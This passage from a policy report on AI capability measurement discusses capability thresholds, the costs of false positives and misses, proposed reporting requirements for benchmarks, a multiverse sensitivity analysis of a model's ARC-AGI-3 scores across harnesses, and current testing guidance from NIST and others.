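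A developer can estimate training computation before anyone has tested the model, and the estimate doesn't depend on a harness, a scoring rule or a human baseline. But the Provider Adapter raised Astra's best score by 37 points without additional training, and a rule based only on training computation would miss such a gain. Better training methods can also produce an equally capable model with less computation. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models need closer examination, but a poor measure of what they can do.

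Developers' safety policies mostly use thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before the release of a model at the High level and during the development of one at the Critical level.

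Such thresholds still require hard judgements, including how much help is "meaningful" and which harness a tester should use, but they directly concern the harm itself. A system with no long-term memory could never reach 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, so a safety rule that applied only to AGI would not cover it, even though the system might still be able to break into a bank.

Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can set these up without anyone deciding whether a system is superintelligent. The definition of "super intelligence" would matter much more if a later, binding law applied only to systems that met it.

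### False alarms and missed changes

Anyone who acts on a test result can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive means acting on a change that hasn't happened, as when a company loses a licence because a system was wrongly judged to be AGI. A false negative means failing to act on a change that has happened. Lowering the threshold for action reduces false negatives but causes more false positives.

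Let *p* be the probability that the change is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false positive and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*, so acting is better when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The table applies this rule to three decisions. The costs are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters.

| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss | Act if *p* is above |
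|---|---|---|---|
| End a partner's licence | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Order an outside audit | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Tighten security around the model | 1 | 19 | 5% |

In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a high score left one reader 43% confident that a system was general and another 14% confident. With these costs, both should want tighter security, only the more confident one should want an audit, and neither should end the licence. They can therefore agree on two of the three decisions without agreeing on whether the system is AGI.

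80,000 Hours uses an analogy to argue for a low threshold. If 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to board. The analogy works because missing a flight is far less bad than dying. It supports precautions against advanced AI that have small downsides more strongly than those with large ones, such as stopping all development, which would delay any benefits.

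The harm from a miss could be very large. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Portfolio stresses that these are judgements about an unprecedented risk, not measured frequencies. They are too uncertain to give *M* a precise value, but they are a good reason not to treat it as small.

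If a regulator sets a low threshold and acts whenever *p* exceeds 5%, about 19 of every 20 alarms just above that level will be false, and people may start to ignore them. Low thresholds therefore suit actions that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing.

The best threshold also differs between a developer, which bears most of the loss from a delayed release, and the public, which bears much of the loss from a disaster. If the developer in the table's last row bears the full loss from a false positive but only a tenth of the loss from a miss, its threshold for tighter security rises from 5% to 34% (calculated for this report). At a probability of 14%, tighter security would then be worthwhile for society as a whole but not for the developer.

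## What would a standard for reporting and using these results require?

Someone who has chosen a threshold for acting still needs a test result to compare with it. A reporting standard would specify what testers should fix, what they should publish and when, so that others could check the result. It would need at least seven requirements, listed here in the order a tester would meet them.

1. Name the construct and the reference population. Without them, readers can't tell what a score of 70% measures or whose performance it is set against.
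2. Fix the tasks, the harness and the reasoning effort. If these differ between models, a gap in scores may come from the software or the budget.
3. Publish the scoring rule and the human baseline before testing. A tester who chooses them afterwards may favour one model, even without meaning to.
4. Have an independent body run the test on private items. A developer that has the items can train on them, and one that runs its own test can repeat it until the score looks good.
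5. Report the uncertainty and a sensitivity analysis. Error bars cover chance, but they don't show how far the tester's own choices moved the score.
6. Number each version of the test and keep a public log of changes. Otherwise readers may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.
7. State in advance what result would support what decision. Once the result is known, people who gain or lose by the decision have a reason to reinterpret it.

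### Putting the requirements into practice

Whether to use the same harness for every model depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) separates how a model produces its answers from how testers mark them. (The Network is a group of governments, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.) Marking should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions. But if the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. A standard therefore can't prescribe one harness for all purposes, but it can require testers to state their purpose first.

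Testers who adapt a prompt or harness to a model should use different items from the ones they report scores on. The International Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests trying things out on two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80% of the items and reporting the score on the remaining 20 to 30%. On a small test, this split makes the reported score much less precise. A quarter of the 55 semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3 is about 14 games. If a model solved half of them, the standard error would be 13 points, compared with 7 points for all 55 (calculated for this report, counting each game as solved or unsolved). Tuning on the public games and keeping every private game for the final run would avoid this loss of precision.

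The scoring rule also has to cover repeated attempts. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the tester allows five attempts. The system scores 30% if the tester averages the attempts, 83% if one success is enough, and 16% if most attempts must succeed (calculated for this report). Each rule is defensible for some purpose, so a tester who hasn't committed to one can choose among very different scores.

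To report uncertainty, evaluators must also decide what the score estimates. Statistical guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. If a model always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right, its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 60%, and running it again gives no new information. As an estimate of its accuracy on the wider pool, however, that 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points (calculated for this report). Claims about general intelligence concern the wider pool, so the larger error should be reported with them.

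An independent tester needs rules on conflicts of interest. ARC Prize's donors include AI companies, so its testing policy requires it to disclose all donors, deny them access to the private games, and keep staff with an interest in a company out of decisions about testing that company. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result. NIST has started a programme that tests systems on data their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

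The International Network recommends numbering versions of a test the way programmers number versions of software. In "v1.0.0", the first number changes when the test's design changes, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when a bug is fixed. Under this scheme, ARC-AGI-3 should have become version 2.0.0 in April 2026, when ARC Prize changed the human baseline and the cap on level scores.

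A log should cover the published scores too. After OpenAI revised its launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested a norm that companies say what changed whenever they revise a number. The log would also help with smaller discrepancies. TNW noticed that François Chollet gave Astra's score with the Standard harness as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%.

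### Trying every defensible combination

The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one choice at a time, as in the table for the invented model M, but it can miss cases where two choices matter only together. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes a more thorough method. The researcher lists the defensible options at each step, runs the analysis for every combination and reports the whole spread of results.

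They demonstrate it on two studies by other psychologists, who had reported that the fertile phase of the menstrual cycle makes single women less religious and women in relationships more so. To reach this result, the psychologists had to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate a woman's cycle day, who counts as single and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues took most of the alternatives from other papers by the same research group. For the first study this gave

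5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations,

of which 60 were inconsistent, leaving 120.

The published analysis was statistically significant (*p* = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations had *p*-values below the usual limit of 0.05. That is 6%, close to the 5% expected if there were no effect. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations were significant. Much of the variation came from one questionnaire answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship.

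Steegen and colleagues recommend reducing such variation at its source, which they call deflating the multiverse. A clearer survey question about relationship status would have cut the first study's 120 combinations to 40, and better theory can also rule out options. Preregistration (committing to an analysis before seeing the data) stops researchers from picking the analysis with the most pleasing result, but it can't reduce the variation, and readers still don't see what the other analyses would have shown.

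The method requires someone to judge which options are reasonable. Steegen and colleagues admit this but argue that reporting only one of many combinations is more misleading. They would include every plausible option, not only the most plausible one. But if one option is clearly the best, the results under the others are uninformative.

### Astra against an 85% bar

ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which is enough for a small multiverse analysis. If a contract set the pass mark at 85%, a figure invented here for illustration, all six Adapter runs would pass, with scores from 96.7% to 99.9%, and all six Standard runs would fail, with scores from 17.5% to 62.7%. Whether Astra passes therefore depends entirely on the harness, even though changing the reasoning effort moves the Standard score by as much as 45 points.

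The table shows what happens with other bars (calculated for this report).

| Bar | Standard runs that pass | Adapter runs that pass | Choices that can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Harness and effort |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Harness and effort |
| 85% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Harness only |
| 97% | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Harness and effort |
| 99% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Harness and effort |

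Whether a run passes depends only on the harness for any bar above 62.7% and up to 96.7%, so the example holds even if 85% isn't exactly the right bar. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, although ARC Prize ran each setting only once. The best Standard run misses the 85% bar by 22 points, or about 12 games, and the worst Adapter run clears it by about 6 games.

The two columns have to stay separate. Six of the 12 runs pass, but that doesn't mean Astra has a 50% chance of passing, because adding six more effort levels with the Standard harness might lower that share to a third without changing Astra. The average of the 12 scores, 71.5%, is no better as a summary, since no run came within 8 points of it.

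Two choices are also too few for a full analysis. A fuller one would add the choice of scoring rule (completion, plain ratio or squared ratio) and human baseline (the second-best player or the median). That makes 72 combinations, but completion doesn't use a baseline, so only 60 are distinct.

The scoring rule could well overturn the result. If Astra completed every level in its 62.7% run at the same pace, it would score 79% under the plain ratio and 100% for completion, and so pass without the Adapter. If it instead matched the human pace on some levels and failed the rest, it would score 62.7% under all three rules (calculated for this report). ARC Prize could check this by rescoring the runs it already has. Until then, the finding that only the harness matters applies only to the two choices in the table.

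The right harness depends on whether the aim is to see what Astra can do or to compare it with other models, so more runs would not show which harness is right. Stating first what the benchmark is meant to measure would remove half of the analyses in the multiverse.

Reynolds's band for the AGI score is a very small multiverse analysis, because it varies only one weight. A full multiverse analysis would suit time horizons better, because METR has already tried many changes to its calculation one at a time, and most of those changes require no new runs.

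### What guidance exists?

Guidance on testing language models grew quickly in 2026, but most of it is voluntary and much of it is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft AI 800-2 on 30 January and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST calls these practices preliminary, and in July the International Network was still citing the January draft.

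NIST (2026) followed in August with another draft, AI 200-2, and took comments until 6 October. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) says the draft helps organisations build their own evaluations in four stages instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This suits a hospital that wants to check software for its own wards, but it does little for comparisons between models, since two organisations that follow the draft faithfully may end up with different tests.

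The International Network published its guidance in July 2026. The Network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The guidance covers automated tests that evaluators reuse from others. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results or agentic evaluations, in which a model acts over many steps. ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks are agentic, so the guidance is not written for them, though the Network says that many of its practices still apply.

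Bean and colleagues turned their review of 445 benchmarks into a checklist with eight headings, from defining the phenomenon to justifying the test's validity. They suggest that benchmark makers publish the completed checklist and explain each item they skipped. When they applied it to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, they found a clear definition and a large, varied set of questions, but no questions kept private and no analysis of errors. GSM8K's makers had given their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would let every model answer with an expression that the scoring program calculates, so that scores don't depend on whether the tester supplies a calculator.

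The checklist has already had some influence. The International Network's section on constructs repeats several of the checklist's items almost word for word, so agreement between the two documents is not independent support for those items.

The table compares these two documents and ARC Prize's testing policy, as it stood in November 2026, with the seven requirements.

| Requirement | International Network | Bean and colleagues | ARC Prize |
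|---|---|---|---|
| Construct and population | Construct yes, human baseline optional | Construct yes, human baseline not required | Human baseline for every version |
| Tasks, harness, effort | Document settings and fit them to the purpose | Check the effect of answer formats | Two labelled harnesses, published settings |
| Scoring rule and baseline in advance | Through preregistration | Reasons required, but no timing | No rule on timing |
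| Independent run, private items | Written for outside testers | Held-out items | Yes |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Uncertainty, and the effect of each change in tuning | Uncertainty | Often several effort levels, but single runs |
| Versions and log | Yes | Only for reused data | No log required |
| Decision stated in advance | Purpose only | No | No |

The last row is the weakest, because readers can't tell from a purpose such as "assess the risk of misuse" what anyone will do if the result is 40% or 90%.

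ARC Prize's policy says only that it "may report" results under two conditions, though it promises to label the harness for each result. A developer could therefore still have a high Adapter score with no Standard score next to it. TNW overstated the commitment when it wrote that the Foundation will publish both results side by side from now on.

The standards and reporting efforts described here do not set rules for claims about general intelligence. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a general framework on AI testing that would fit with current and future standards from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have focused on the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software for hiring. STREAM, a reporting checklist from 2025, covers tests for chemical and biological dangers.

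The closest thing to a legal requirement is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The International Network notes that the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that a result must not come from a flaw in the test, must carry over to real conditions, and must be repeatable by other testers. These are good principles, but a developer could meet the reproducibility requirement with either of Astra's harnesses.

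### Would a standard do more harm than good?

A standard might entrench a bad measure of intelligence. Once laws and contracts refer to a test, replacing it is slow, and the easiest tests to standardise are those a computer can mark. The International Network warns that automatic marking creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score instead of the ability testers care about. This could be a serious problem, because in METR's late 2026 results, models did worst on work that needs judgement, which is also the hardest to mark automatically.

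Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that reliability should be a goal of evaluation in its own right, as well as accuracy. Suppose one system always solves the same half of the tasks, and another solves each task half of the time. Both score 50% on average. An employer could safely give the first system the tasks it always solves, but couldn't rely on the second for any task.

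The best answer to this objection is to standardise what testers disclose and leave the choice of test open. But disclosure can also become a routine. A writer for Corporate Compliance Insights has seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Someone could meet all seven disclosure requirements with a worthless test, but readers would at least have the information they need to see that it was worthless.

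Publishing the rules in advance also lets developers know what to train for. Private items limit this, though developers can still practise on similar ones. ARC Prize plans a new version of its test about once a year and watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This check is most needed when a model scores nearly 100% on both sets, but then there is almost no gap, whether or not the model had seen the games before.

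Publishing the complete records of a private test would reveal its items. A reasonable compromise is to publish the settings and scores and let an auditor see the full records under a confidentiality agreement.

Cost is a stronger objection. The 12 Astra runs cost $358,503, and repeating each five times would cost about $1.8 million (both calculated for this report). Few universities could pay that to test one model. The International Network leaves open which steps testers with little money should prioritize.

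However, much of the information costs far less to obtain. Rescoring old runs under another rule costs almost nothing. Running each harness at only the highest and lowest effort settings would have cost $116,678, about a third of the full price, and running both at max effort alone, $43,430. Either plan would have shown that the 85% verdict depends on the harness (calculated for this report). A sensible rule would require testers to test the choices most likely to matter first and to list the combinations they left out.

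A standard can also favour certain developers through its interface or its entry rules. Any common interface will suit some models better than others, as OpenAI complained in July. To be eligible for ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, a commercial model generally has to come from a provider that earns more than $10 million a month. The Foundation argues that companies with many customers are under pressure to build models that do well in general, not just on a benchmark. That is plausible, but the rule excludes a small company with an unusual and possibly better system, unless the company makes its full solution open source and ARC Prize selects it for verification. Reporting results from both a common harness and the developer's preferred one would address OpenAI's complaint. The revenue rule needs a different remedy, such as a few places for small developers under closer inspection.

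Researchers can measure whether a standard helps, and NIST has published a case for studying the effects of AI standards. One simple measure is the share of benchmarks with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which was 16.0% in Bean and colleagues' review of papers published up to 2024. If that share is no higher a few years after the new guidance, the guidance isn't working.

### What can testers agree on now?

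Most of the seven requirements don't depend on how intelligence is defined. Chollet and OpenAI can disagree about AGI and still report the harness, the reasoning effort, the scoring rule, the number of items, the version and every later correction. Private testing by an outside body and a sensitivity analysis don't require a shared definition either. These rules could be adopted immediately, and violations would be easy to detect.

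People would have to agree on what general intelligence means before using a score to judge whether a system has it. They would have to decide which abilities count and how much, whether strength in one can offset weakness in another, whether memory software is part of the system, and whether to compare the system with a typical adult, an expert or a panel. More careful testing can inform these decisions but can't settle them.

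The parties to a contract can define what they want to measure without waiting for wider agreement on what counts as AGI. For instance, they could agree that a score of 85% on private games with a named harness triggers an outside audit but doesn't change the licence. A public standards body's label would also affect people who never accepted its definition. For now, such a body could certify that a tester obtained a score in the way the report describes, but it would have no agreed basis for certifying that a system is AGI.
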